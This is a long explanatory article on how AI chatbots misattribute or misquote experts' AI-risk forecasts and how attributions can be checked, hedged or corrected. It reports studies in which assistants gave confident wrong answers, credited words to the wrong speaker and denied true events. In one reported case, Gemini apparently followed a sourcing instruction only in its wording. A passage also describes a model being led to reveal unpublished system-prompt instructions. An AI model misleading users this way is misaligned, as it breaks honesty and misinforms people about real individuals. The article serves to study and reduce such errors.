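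*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Jackson and colleagues in which models were less likely to explain probabilities when the scenario was severe or the user sounded anxious. If this holds for AI risk, a frightened person who asks about extinction is less likely to learn what an expert's 10% means. The paper also cites Ulmer and colleagues, who found that models hedge little because they favour helpful and decisive answers.

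### One person's words under another's name

Ukraine's economy minister, Yulia Svyrydenko, called a minerals agreement with the United States "balanced and fair". ChatGPT attributed the words to President Volodymyr Zelensky, although the page it cited named her. The EBU doesn't explain the error. One possibility is that Zelensky's name appears much more often in text about the agreement. If so, misattribution is most likely when a famous person and an obscure one speak on the same subject, as when Hubinger's estimate appears in an article about Coxon.

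Assistants also attributed people's opinions to the organisations that reported them. Copilot credited the German broadcaster ZDF with an analysis of climate change and forest fires that came from Clair Barnes, a researcher at Imperial College London. Gemini listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among the critics of Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, because SVT had covered the criticism. Other answers omitted the speaker. Copilot, for example, took a Czech politician's praise of NATO from an interview and stated it as fact. In all, 6% of the answers had significant problems separating opinion from fact.

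A model may also misattribute claims because it confuses what someone believes with what is true. Mirac Suzgun and colleagues tested 24 models for this confusion, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, with 13,000 questions based on 1,000 true and false statements. When a user wrote "I believe that" before a false statement and asked whether the user believed it, models often corrected the statement instead of acknowledging the belief (summarised in Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, 2025).

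Models were much better at recognising false beliefs held by third parties, the case that matters for attribution, than those held by the user. Dolan (2025), in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth*, reports that newer models recognised 95% of false beliefs held by people such as "James" or "Mary", compared with 62.6% of those stated in the first person. GPT-4o's accuracy on the user's beliefs fell from 98.2% when they were true to 64.4% when they were false.

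The 95% offers limited reassurance because the questions state what Mary believes, whereas a model asked what Yoshua Bengio believes usually has to recall or find it. The statements in the questions were also clearly true or false, but nobody knows whether a forecast of catastrophe by 2050 is right.

Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, studied the problem with first-person beliefs in ten open-weight models by replacing "believe" with 17 other expressions. With "I believe", accuracy was 28 percentage points lower for false statements than for true ones. The gap grew to 50 points with "I vaguely remember". With "I seriously doubt", accuracy was 14 points higher for false statements.

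The researchers then examined the reasoning the models wrote out before answering. When a model had checked whether the statement was true, it answered correctly about a false belief only 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% when it had not. That comparison could not prove that the checking caused the errors, so they changed the instructions. For a group of four verbs including "believe" and "think", forbidding fact-checking raised accuracy on false beliefs from 48.3% to 80.7%, and requiring it lowered accuracy to 37.2%. The models could do the task but tended to answer whether the statement was true instead of answering the question about belief.

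A model that did the same with a named researcher might answer "Did LeCun call the risk smaller than an asteroid strike?" by arguing about the size of the risk. The third-person results suggest that newer models rarely make this mistake when the prompt states the belief. Nguyen and Salim did not test third-person beliefs or closed models such as ChatGPT.

### Pages found by searching

A model that uses retrieval first has to find the right page. CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes a test that the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University ran in February 2025. The researchers gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They used ten articles from each of 20 publishers, for a total of 1,600 queries across the eight tools. They chose only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search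 returned the original article in the first three results.

The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. Perplexity was wrong on 37% and Grok 3 on 94%. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 articles but used hedging language in only 15 of its 200 answers, and it never declined to answer. DeepSeek credited the wrong source 115 times out of 200. 154 of Grok 3's citations led to error pages.

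Few people use a chatbot to identify an excerpt, and the researchers ran each query only once. Some publishers had blocked the tools from reading their sites, which excuses a failure to find the article but not a confident wrong answer. A tool could decline to answer, as Copilot did on more questions than it answered.

Some tools cited copies of articles on sites such as Yahoo News instead of the originals, and copies can have different dates. A model that found only the later copy of Fortune's story about Bengio would date his warning seven months late.

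A model can also cite a real page that contains errors. According to the EBU, Radio-Canada found that 58% of the 108 citations in ChatGPT's answers to its questions were to Wikipedia. It suggested that a copyright dispute with OpenAI might explain the high share. A model that relied on Wikipedia's P(doom) table in November 2026 would have repeated the table's errors about Legg and Holden Karnofsky, and a user who followed the link would have found the same errors there.

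Searching does not remove the model's own errors either. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 10% of the pages a search tool finds misreport a statement and that the model misreports 10% of what it reads. If the errors are independent and never cancel out, 81% of the answers (0.9 × 0.9) are correct.

The EBU judged sourcing the most common serious problem, affecting 31% of answers, often because the cited page did not contain the claim. In one case, Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's site about Elon Musk making a Nazi salute, and concluded that "according to 1tv.ge" he had not made one. A model that found no warning from a researcher could make the same mistake and report that she sees no danger.

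### Questions with a mistaken premise

If a user asks "Why did Dr. Varga predict extinction by 2030?", a model can answer directly only by accepting that she did. Models are more likely to do this when they refuse fewer questions. The assistants refused only 17 of the 3,113 questions in the EBU's full set. The EBU also cites NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, which found that chatbots left 31% of questions unanswered in August 2024 and none a year later. NewsGuard thought this helped explain why chatbots were giving more false information about the news.

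The EBU's questions came from real audiences and were not designed to contain false premises, but the instructions that preceded them had a similar effect. Each broadcaster asked the assistants to use its own reporting where possible. Gemini often responded with phrases such as "according to CBC News" while citing other outlets or nothing. Evaluators found incorrect or uncheckable claims of this kind in 54% of Gemini's answers, and in no more than 4% of any other assistant's. The EBU suspects that Gemini followed the instruction only in its wording. A user who writes "Using Hinton's own statements, explain when AI will take over" could similarly get a general forecast misattributed to Hinton.

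A model can also be too suspicious of true claims. Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams spent just over nine months on the International Space Station instead of a planned eight days, but when the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked Gemini why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, it denied that this had happened and suggested that the user was thinking of a science-fiction film. A model that assumes dramatic claims are probably mistaken could likewise wrongly deny that Hubinger, an Anthropic employee, put the chance of AI killing everyone above 10%.

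### Old views in the present tense

Pope Francis died in April 2025. A month later, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all named him as the current pope in answers to the EBU's questions. Copilot's answer also gave the date of his death. An answer based only on training data can't include events after that data ends, but Copilot had cited a page and still failed to connect the two facts.

Assistants also presented old news as current. In a response to the BBC, Copilot wrote that a bird flu vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford", citing a BBC article from 2006. According to Yle's journalists, assistants often combined articles from different dates into one misleading account.

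Some chatbots were still missing recent events in 2026. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026) describes a test by the magazine Wired soon after the United States captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. One chatbot replied, "That didn't happen." The systems could search the web, but a system that can search won't necessarily do so when a question requires it.

It is harder to keep a model's information current about people's opinions than about who holds public office, because a researcher may revise an estimate in a single post, while the election of a new pope produces thousands of articles. A model that learned about Daniel Kokotajlo's views mainly from January 2026 coverage could miss his later change of mind.

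### Whether newer models do better

The tests give different answers, partly because they measured different abilities.

| Study | Systems | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| EBU, BBC answers only | ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, December 2024 and May–June 2025 | Answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37% |
| CJR | Eight search tools, February 2025 | Paid versions of Perplexity and Grok gave more right answers than free ones, but also more wrong ones |
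| Peters and Chin-Yee | Ten models, the newest tested in March 2025 | Most newer models drew broader conclusions |
| Suzgun and colleagues, as reported by Nature Asia | 24 models from before and after May 2024 | Falsity of a third person's belief lowered accuracy by 15.5% in older models and 1.6% in newer ones |

The BBC's comparison covers 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second. The overall improvement is unlikely to be due to chance, and it occurred even though the first round used paid versions of several assistants and the second used free ones. The share of answers with significant accuracy problems fell only from 31% to 25%, which could be due to chance with samples of this size. ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve on accuracy. The share of answers that confused opinion with fact fell from 12% to 3%.

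Peters and Chin-Yee used some of their older models through a programming interface and most of the newer ones through public websites, where they couldn't control the temperature. That may account for part of the difference, but it cannot explain Meta's results, because they ran both LLaMA models in the same way and the newer one did far worse.

The EBU rated the free assistants available in mid-2025, and Nguyen and Salim's 2026 experiments left out closed frontier models. None of these studies covers the strongest systems of late 2026, which may misquote people much less often. A writer who cites the EBU's 12% should therefore give the date and the versions tested, just as they would date a researcher's old estimate.

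## How a model can check an attribution

A model with a search tool can catch many of these errors before it answers, provided that it looks for the person's own words and doesn't stop at the first page that repeats the claim. The check has seven steps:

1. Split the claim into speaker, outcome, strength, condition, time frame and date.
2. Follow links and citations back to the original source.
3. Compare any quotation with the original, word for word.
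4. Read the question the speaker was answering and the passage around the answer.
5. Compare the outcome, strength, condition and time frame with those in the claim.
6. Find out when the speaker made the statement, which may be long before the page went online.
7. Search for a later statement by the same person, including a denial.

Finding the original statement is usually the hardest step, and most of the others depend on it. If the model can't find it, the claim is unverified but not necessarily false, since a remark made over dinner at a conference may be genuine and leave no trace. The later steps show what needs correcting, which may be only the date.

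A model can easily skip the search for later statements because the claim already looks confirmed. But an exact match with a 2021 interview shows only what the person said then, and they may have changed their view since.

### Which source to prefer

| Source, from strongest to weakest | What it can establish | Common faults |
|---|---|---|
| Recording of the whole exchange | The words, the tone and the question | Misleading cuts, forgery |
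| The speaker's own post or paper | The wording the speaker chose | Later edits, deletion |
| Published interview | The question and answer together | Editing and transcription errors |
| News paraphrase | How a reporter understood the speaker | Missing conditions and dates |
| List of estimates | Where to look for the original | Numbers without questions |

This order is for establishing what someone said on a particular occasion, but a careful post can be better evidence of what they think than a recording, because people speak loosely. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote *My AI Opinions* after someone misinterpreted his beliefs, so he could refer people to one page. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. A model asked for his timeline should prefer that page to an offhand remark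 on a podcast, unless the remark is newer.

Even a good paraphrase can leave out a speaker's uncertainty. In the Google DeepMind podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), Legg said that "minimal AGI", his term for AI that can do the cognitive things people typically can, could be one year away or five, and guessed about two. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he believes it could arrive in roughly two years. That is a fair summary of his guess, but it omits the range of one to five years.

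Lists of AI risk estimates vary widely in how clearly they define each figure. AI Impacts publishes one that gives an outcome, a year and a source for each estimate. It includes two figures from 2020 for the philosopher Toby Ord. He gives a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120, and a 20% chance if something more intelligent than people arrives this century, so a reader can see why the numbers differ. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, places people's percentages on a scale with Russian roulette and shark attacks. The scale shows how large the percentages are, but PauseAI doesn't define most of them.

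An entry in a list can also change when the person has said nothing new. A June 2025 copy of Wikipedia's *P(doom)* article listed Sam Altman's estimate as more than 50%. It cited a 2016 news story that quoted him as saying AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", so an editor had apparently turned "most likely" into a number. An early 2026 copy listed his estimate as more than 0% and cited a different interview. A model should use such a list to find the original statements and not quote its numbers as the person's words.

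### Why ten articles can be one source

If ten newspapers print the same news agency story, a search returns ten pages, but only one reporter heard the speaker, and if she misheard, all ten pages repeat her mistake.

Suppose a model starts with even odds that Dr. Varga made a certain remark, then finds a report that is nine times as likely to appear if she made the remark as if she didn't. The odds rise from 1:1 to 9:1, a probability of 90%. An equally strong report from a second, independent reporter would raise the odds to 81:1, or about 99%. Nine reprints of the first report would leave the odds at 9:1. A model that counted the reprints as independent reports would multiply the odds by nine ten times and reach about 3.5 billion to one.

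Copied stories often share unusual wording, cut a quotation at the same point or repeat the same mistake. A shared mistake is the best evidence of copying, because two reporters who independently quote the same speech will have the same correct words.

In one extreme case, Axios traced an online panic among millions of people to Jacob Coxon's resignation post. Once a model has opened the post, counting the articles about it doesn't help check what Coxon said. An article helps only if its reporter found something new, for example by interviewing him.

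The two copies of Wikipedia's table also count as one source. Both list Shane Legg at "c. 5–50%" and cite the same interview, with the same retrieval date. *If Anyone Builds It* also prints the interview question, so it probably draws on the original interview. It is further evidence of what the interview contains, but not evidence that Legg gave the estimate a second time.

### A worked check: Shane Legg's 5–50%

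Someone who read only Legg's row in Wikipedia's table in November 2026 might write: "In 2025 Shane Legg put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5–50%." The seven steps give these results:

1. The claim names Legg as the speaker, extinction caused by AI as the outcome, 5–50% as the probability and 2025 as the date. It has no condition or time frame.
2. The table's citation leads to Alexander Kruel's interview on the forum LessWrong. According to LessWrong's *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*, which uses Kruel's screen name, he sent his questions by email. The answers are therefore Legg's own written words, with no transcriber in between.
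3. Searching the interview for "5–50%" finds nothing. Legg wrote, "I don't know. Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." The claim has no quotation marks, so it isn't a misquotation, but it turns two tentative numbers into the ends of a range.
4. Kruel's question defined "negative" consequences as human extinction, and in a comment below the interview he confirmed that Legg had received this definition. "Extinction" is therefore the right word.
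5. The outcome matches, but the claim omits Legg's doubt that anybody had a good estimate, his limit of one year from something like human-level AI, and the condition in the question, "badly done AI".
6. The interview dates from 2011, and 2025 is only when a Wikipedia editor retrieved it. The copies of the table from June 2025 and early 2026 have no date column, so the mistake probably arose when someone added one.
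7. Two later interviews contain no new probability of extinction and no withdrawal of the old one.

The month of the interview is less certain than the year. Both copies of the table date it 17 May 2011, while another citation gives 17 June. June is more likely because Kruel posted two other interviews in the series on 11 and 15 June, but the corrected sentence needs only the year.

The missing time frame matters because Legg thought humans would probably die out eventually. A reader who takes 5–50% as his estimate for extinction at any time may therefore understate his view.

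A model can't convert the time frame into a calendar date either, because the year starts whenever human-level AI arrives. Legg gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, assuming that no catastrophe halted progress. Attributing "extinction by 2029" to him would credit him with a date he didn't give.

In both later interviews, Patel's *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)* and the Google DeepMind podcast of December 2025, Legg gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. He told Patel that if it hadn't arrived by 2029, someone would tell him he had been wrong, although he had said only 50%. *If Anyone Builds It* notes that he also signed the 2023 Statement on AI Risk, but he gave no number by signing it. Legg may have given another estimate elsewhere, so the correction should include the date of his answer and not present it as his current view.

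A different search result could have led to the opposite error. NZEdge's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg*, a condensed version of a 2017 news article, quotes the beginning of Legg's answer, including the contrast between one year and a million years. It stops just before the percentages. A model that found only this page might conclude that Legg had declined to give any figure.

A correct version of the claim is "In 2011, when asked about human extinction from badly done AI, Shane Legg wrote that he didn't know how likely extinction was within a year of roughly human-level AI: 'Maybe 5%, maybe 50%.'"

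### Matching quotations automatically

A program can compare a quotation with its source word for word faster and more reliably than a language model can. It first removes trivial differences, such as extra spaces or curly versus straight quotation marks, and then searches the source for the exact string. If there is no match, it can look for the closest passage and show both versions.

A simple search for the whole quotation can miss a fair quotation that has been edited. *If Anyone Builds It*, for example, prints Legg's answer with a bracketed capital letter and an ellipsis replacing the words about a million years. A better program splits the quotation at the ellipsis, checks that the pieces appear in the right order, and displays the missing words so that someone can judge whether the cut changes the meaning.

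A program that checks quotations should report every changed word inside quotation marks, however short. If it allows for a few typing errors, it will treat "AI could kill everyone" and "AI would kill everyone" as the same quotation, because they differ by only one letter.

A quotation can also match a source word for word and still be credited to the wrong speaker. The transcript of the Google DeepMind podcast interview with Legg runs the host's and guest's words together without names. Near the end, the host, Hannah Fry, says "AGI is not a distant thought experiment anymore". A program that searched the transcript for that sentence would find it and could credit it to Legg. The sentence appears under Fry's name in a short list of quotations above the transcript on the same page.

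### Testing whether a source supports a claim

A program can't check a paraphrase by searching for its exact words, so it has to judge the meaning. One approach is to split an answer into single claims and check each separately. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* applies this to medical answers, comparing each fact with documents the system has retrieved. The uncorrected sentence about Legg would become four claims: he gave an estimate, he gave it in 2025, it was 5–50%, and it concerned human extinction from AI. Checking each claim against the interview would show that the date is wrong, even though most of the sentence looks right.

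Splitting does not detect omissions, because a missing condition or time frame leaves no claim to check. The model should therefore also list the qualifications in the source and check that the answer includes each one.

Retrieval systems can also lose context when they cut documents into short pieces and fetch only those that seem relevant. The piece containing "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" may not include Kruel's definition of "negative" or the one-year limit. For an interview, the system should fetch the question along with the answer.

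Rashkin and colleagues defined what it means for a source to support a statement in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021). Their framework, "attributable to identified sources" (AIS), starts with statements that make sense by themselves, then extends to those that depend on context. For example, a reader can't judge "He put it at 5–50%" without knowing who "he" is and what "it" refers to. The usual test is to put "according to this page" before the statement and ask whether a competent reader would agree.

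*On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering* (2025) describes several ways to apply the idea:

- In the original AIS method, people read the source and decide whether it fully supports the statement.
- AutoAIS replaces them with a program trained to predict whether one text follows from another.
- AttrScore, a language model trained for the task, labels a citation as attributable, extrapolatory, contradictory or non-attributable.

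The finer labels are useful for attributions. "Extrapolatory" would suit a claim that goes beyond its source, such as "Legg wants AI development to stop". The date in "In 2025" is a different kind of error, because the interview contradicts it. The paper also recommends checking individual sentences, since a judgement about a whole document doesn't show readers where the support is.

None of these methods shows whether the source is right. Wikipedia's table fully supports the sentence "In 2025 Shane Legg put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5–50%", so the sentence would pass a perfect AIS test. The test is useful only after the model has traced the claim back to the interview.

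### How reliable the automated checks are

*On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering* reports that AutoAIS scores agreed closely with human ratings in earlier studies, but its own evaluation used human judgements instead. A strong correlation with human ratings doesn't guarantee that AutoAIS is right about a particular sentence.

Even an accurate checker raises many false alarms when most claims are supported. Suppose it catches 90% of unsupported claims and wrongly flags 10% of supported ones, and that 100 claims out of 1,000 are unsupported. It will flag 90 unsupported claims and 90 supported ones, so half of its flags will be wrong. The 820 claims it approves will include 10 unsupported ones. A model should reread the source when a claim is flagged, because deleting every flagged claim would remove as many real expert warnings as misattributed ones.

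A working link is weak evidence that a source supports a claim. *When fluency outpaces provenance* describes SourceCheckup, a test of whether the sources that models cite support their medical statements. Some answers with valid links were not fully supported, even when the models used retrieval. The paper distinguishes between whether a source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the purpose. Wikipedia's table exists and supports the sentence about Legg, but it is not an adequate source for it.

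In *Prompt matters*, a study of chatbot answers about a urological disease, two reviewers opened each source a chatbot cited and sorted the results into four groups.

| Citation | Linked page contains the information | Linked page does not contain it |
|---|---|---|
| Real source | Sound citation | Invented content under a real reference |
| Link does not lead to the source named | Right information under the wrong reference | Invented source and invented content |

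Invented content attributed to a real source is the hardest error for a reader to notice, because the link works and the title looks relevant. For example, a link cited for a researcher's forecast of human extinction might lead to a real interview in which she never mentions extinction.

These studies concern medicine, where a claim usually has a published paper or guideline behind it. A forecast about AI may exist only as a remark in a two-hour video, which is harder for a program to find and check.

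### What a model can do without searching

A model without retrieval cannot complete most of the seven steps, but it can still check the claim for internal problems. It can point out that a percentage is given without an outcome or time frame, and it can reject a pair of figures that makes extinction more likely than a broader category that includes it. If it can recall the original well, it may also recognise that a date or job title belongs to a different period.

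Asking such a model for a reference does not verify an attribution, because the model can invent the reference. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* tested this with ten topics in neurocritical care and no retrieval. The rate of invented references differed between topics, though the researchers treat that difference as a hypothesis for further study. They warn that the same prompt may produce different references each time.

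If a model gives three different dates for a statement in three attempts, as DeepSeek-V3 did when asked for Adam Kalai's birthday, it is probably guessing. Agreement between attempts is weaker evidence that an answer is correct, since a model that has learned a popular misquotation may repeat it every time.

A model can also state how confident it is. Its confidence is well calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when it says it is 80% sure. OpenAI's results for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reproduce, show that calibration can worsen during training. On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities the model assigned to the options A to D matched its accuracy closely after pretraining and less closely after later training. Confidence that a model expresses in words may be further off, as in the Tow Center's test, where ChatGPT was often wrong but seldom hedged.

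Good calibration overall can also hide poor calibration on obscure claims. Suppose a model assigns 80% confidence to each of 100 attributions, half of them famous and half obscure. If it gets 49 of the famous ones and 31 of the obscure ones right, its overall accuracy is 80%, which matches its confidence. But its accuracy on the obscure ones, which users are least able to check, is only 62%.

### When the original is out of reach

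A paywall may leave only the headline and opening lines visible. In the coverage of Coxon, the mistake was often in the headline, while the correct words appeared further down. A model that can read only a headline should treat it as weak evidence and look for the speaker's own post or another outlet that quotes the passage at length.

If a post has been deleted, an archive may hold a dated copy. A screenshot is weaker evidence because anyone can edit one, but if several outlets each captured the post themselves, their copies are independent evidence that it existed. People sometimes delete posts because they are closing an account or clearing out everything they have written, so a deletion alone does not show that they retracted the claim.

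A text search can't find untranscribed audio, and automatic transcripts contain errors. The transcript of Legg's podcast has "Demis Asabis" for his co-founder Demis Hassabis and "Ben Goetzel" for the researcher Ben Goertzel, so a search for the correct names would miss those passages. Errors in numbers are a greater danger, because "fifteen" and "fifty" sound alike. A model that can process audio should check the passage against the recording. Otherwise, it should say that the figure comes from an automatic transcript.

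A model should put a recording at the top of the ranking only if it can establish where the recording came from. A forged video can show a researcher saying something she never said, and its transcript will look like any other. A clip is more likely to be genuine if the full version is on the organiser's channel or if people who were in the room separately reported what she said. A speaker may also dismiss a genuine recording as a forgery, so the model should weigh her denial against the same evidence.

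## How a model should hedge, correct or decline

After checking an attribution, a model still has to word its answer. OpenAI and Anthropic have published instructions on honesty for their models, but most are general, so applying them to a researcher's forecast takes some inference.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) publicly describes how the company's models should behave. OpenAI has since updated it more than once, including on 29 October 2026, when it announced the changes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The October 2026 version has five core values, including honesty and transparency, which according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI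 Updates Its Model Spec*, reviewed the changes and judged the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice. The October 2025 rules are therefore probably still a good guide to what OpenAI wants, though it may have reworded any of them.

In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models not to mislead users by saying something false or withholding information that would materially change their understanding. The facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrased the question. A model that lacks confidence should look for more information, hedge, or explain that it can't give a confident answer. It should leave out uncertain details that the answer doesn't need.

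OpenAI also ranks the possible results from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

One of OpenAI's examples, in which a user asks why one company wants to buy another, is close to the problem of attribution. OpenAI approves of an answer that cites reports, suggests possible motives and adds that neither company has confirmed anything. It rejects answers that state the motive as fact or dismiss the whole question as speculation. Elsewhere, OpenAI lists "sharing inaccurate and potentially damaging information about a person" among the mistakes a model can make while trying to help.

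A user or developer can override the rule against lying only with an explicit instruction, such as a request for made-up statistics in a satirical article. The rule on expressing uncertainty is a guideline, so context alone can override it. For example, a user who asks for a one-line answer might get the claim without the hedge.

Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, as Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*, reported. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. Anthropic also publishes system prompts, the standing instructions that Claude receives with each conversation in the company's apps. In the version of 9 November 2026, Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), three instructions matter here:

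- Claude avoids "persuasive content that attributes fictional quotes to real public figures".
- It keeps disclaimers and caveats brief.
- It "neither confirms nor denies" claims about events after May 2026, when its reliable knowledge ends, if it can't verify them without a search.

The published prompts are incomplete. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) describes asking Claude Fable 5.1 about a feature that its published prompt no longer mentioned. The model described further blocks of instructions, including guidelines for web search and citation. Anthropic may therefore have rules on attribution that outsiders can't read.

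Models do not always follow published rules. For *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (2026), Guo and Wolfe of OpenAI wrote 596 short test conversations covering 225 parts of the Model Spec. GPT-4o complied in 72% of them, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. The gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking was widest, at almost 30 percentage points, in the section that includes factual accuracy. GPT-5 Thinking also graded the answers and may have favoured its own. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they used everyday requests and did not weight them by importance.

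### From general rules to attributions

| Published rule | What it implies for a claim about an expert |
|---|---|
| OpenAI: the facts should not change with the user's phrasing | "Why did she predict it?" should get the same facts as "Did she predict it?" |
| OpenAI: do not withhold what would materially change the user's understanding | An exact quotation still needs the condition the speaker attached |
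| OpenAI: leave out uncertain details the answer does not need | Drop a doubtful conference name, but keep a time limit the speaker set |
| Anthropic: avoid persuasive content with fictional quotations from public figures | Do not invent a percentage or a date for a real person either |

The right-hand column is inference, and a developer could disagree with it. The last row goes furthest beyond the published text, because Anthropic's instruction mentions only quotations. The row extends that instruction because "Hinton puts the risk at 35%" would mislead an audience as much as an invented sentence in quotation marks.

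A rule written for another purpose can prevent accurate quotation. According to Willison, Anthropic added an instruction to the Fable 5.1 prompt against reproducing passages from books and articles "in whole or in part". He connects the new section to a lawsuit over song lyrics. Read strictly, the instruction could also stop the model from quoting one sentence of a published interview. In that case, the model should paraphrase without quotation marks and link to the interview so that the user can read the speaker's own words.

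### Matching the answer to what the check found

The wordings below are about Dr. Varga, the invented researcher who gave a conditional 10% chance of extinction by 2050 at a conference in Oslo.

| Finding | Response | Possible wording |
|---|---|---|
| The original source confirms the claim | State it plainly, with source and date | "Dr. Varga said this at a conference in Oslo in May 2024." |
| The claim lacks a condition | Restore it | "Her 10% assumed that companies would go ahead without better safety methods." |
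| The speaker denies the words and no record settles it | Report the dispute | "A magazine quoted her as saying so, and she denied it." |
| The question has a false premise | Correct it, then answer | "She didn't predict extinction by 2030. Her reason for worrying is…" |
| The search finds no source | Describe the search | "I found nothing like this in her papers or interviews." |
| The user wants a quotation that does not exist | Decline and offer real words | "I can't make up a quotation for her, but in Oslo she said…" |

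When a claim leaves out a condition the expert attached, the model's response should depend on what the user is trying to do. If someone asks only whether Paul Christiano wrote that "most people could die", the model should confirm that he did and give the two conditions he attached. For a user who wants Christiano's overall probability, the model should use a different statement of his, because the conditional one contains no such figure.

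Finding no source is the hardest result to word fairly. "There is no evidence that she said this" sounds like a denial, even if the model looked at only three pages. How much an empty search counts depends on how likely the search was to find a genuine statement. Suppose there is an even chance beforehand that Dr. Varga made the remark. Let r be the share of genuine remarks of that kind that the search would find, and assume that it never turns up a false source. After an empty search, the probability that she made the remark is:

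(1 − r) / (2 − r)

If r is 80%, as it might be for a widely reported post, the probability falls from 50% to about 17%. If r is 5%, as it might be for a comment over dinner, the probability falls only to about 49%. A model can therefore say "I'd expect to find this if it were real" about a supposed front-page interview, but not about a private conversation.

### Four model answers

The first case is a confirmed warning. If someone asks whether an Anthropic employee really put the chance of AI killing everyone at 10%, a model could answer:

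> Yes, though his figure was "more than 10%". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave that estimate for the next ten years in a September 2026 post on X. It was his personal view, and he considers the risk from present models low.

The answer needs no "reportedly", because the post exists and Hubinger wrote it. The last sentence prevents a common misreading without weakening the warning.

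A question about why Daniel Kokotajlo predicted that AI would end the world in 2027 needs a correction first:

> He didn't. In *AI 2027*, the scenario he co-wrote in 2025, superintelligence arrives in late 2027. In one of its two endings, AI kills almost everyone in 2030, but he and his co-authors didn't intend that year as a precise forecast. Kokotajlo does think AI will probably wipe out humanity if nothing changes.

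The model should include the last sentence because a user who learns that the date is false could otherwise wrongly conclude that Kokotajlo isn't worried.

A student might ask if Marvin Minsky really said in 1970 that machines would have human intelligence within eight years. Here the model should report a dispute:

> *Life* magazine quoted him as saying so, but he denied it, and I know of no recording that would settle the question. For an example of his optimism, you could cite a 1967 book in which he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

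The student gets a quotation that nobody disputes, which is more useful than a paragraph about the reliability of magazine journalism.

Finally, someone writing a speech asks for a strong quotation in which Stuart Russell says that superintelligence will arrive by 2030. The model should decline that part of the request:

> I don't know of a statement like that from Russell, and I won't make one up. Asked when AGI might arrive, he told the interviewer Martin Ford, "we can't make any kind of quantitative prediction." He added that, when pressed, he sometimes says he expects it in his children's lifetime.

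The model refuses in one sentence and still gives the speechwriter something to use. If she wants a bolder line, she can present it as her own view.

Fiction is a harder case. OpenAI allows made-up facts when the user has no reasonable expectation of truth, as in satire, but Anthropic has Claude avoid creative writing about real, named public figures altogether. A sketch in which an obviously absurd Russell counts down to doomsday probably won't mislead anyone who reads all of it, but a serious line from it could circulate as a real quotation. An invented professor is therefore a safer choice for any line that sounds plausible.

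### When a guess is worth giving

OpenAI's ranking puts the five results in order but doesn't say how far apart they are, so it can't tell a model when to guess. Some invented scores show what is missing. Give a confident right answer 1 point, a hedged right answer 0.8, no answer 0, a hedged wrong answer −0.5 and a confident wrong answer −2. If p is the probability that the attribution is right, the average scores are:

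- Confident answer: p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2
- Hedged answer: 0.8p − 0.5(1 − p) = 1.3p − 0.5

The model should decline to answer when p is below about 38%, give a hedged answer when p is between about 38% and 88%, and answer confidently when p is above about 88%.

A false claim about a named person can hurt that person as well as the user. If a hedged wrong answer loses 1.5 points and a confident one loses 5, the threshold for hedging rises to about 65% and the threshold for answering confidently rises to about 95%. The order of the five results doesn't change, but a model that is 60% sure what a researcher forecast should now say that it doesn't know. It could also search, which may raise p enough to make the choice easy.

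Developers have sometimes made chatbots decline less often, and NewsGuard partly blamed the drop in refusals for the increase in chatbots' false answers about the news. The chatbots changed in other ways over the same period, so NewsGuard's figures can't show how much of the increase came from answering more questions. If a model declines 40 questions and would have answered 25 of them wrongly, it prevents 25 errors but also withholds 15 correct answers. Whether declining is better depends on how bad the errors are and whether the user can easily look elsewhere.

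### Whose doubt a hedge expresses

An answer about a forecast can involve both the expert's uncertainty about the future and the model's uncertainty about what the expert said. A reader of "Hubinger may see a 10% risk" can't tell which of these "may" expresses.

OpenAI asks models not to express their own uncertainty as a percentage unless someone requests it, but a model can still report a percentage that an expert gave. If a model is 90% sure that Dr. Varga put the risk at 10%, it should not multiply the two and report 9%, because she never gave that number. It could write, "I think Dr. Varga put the risk at 10%, but I'm relying on memory."

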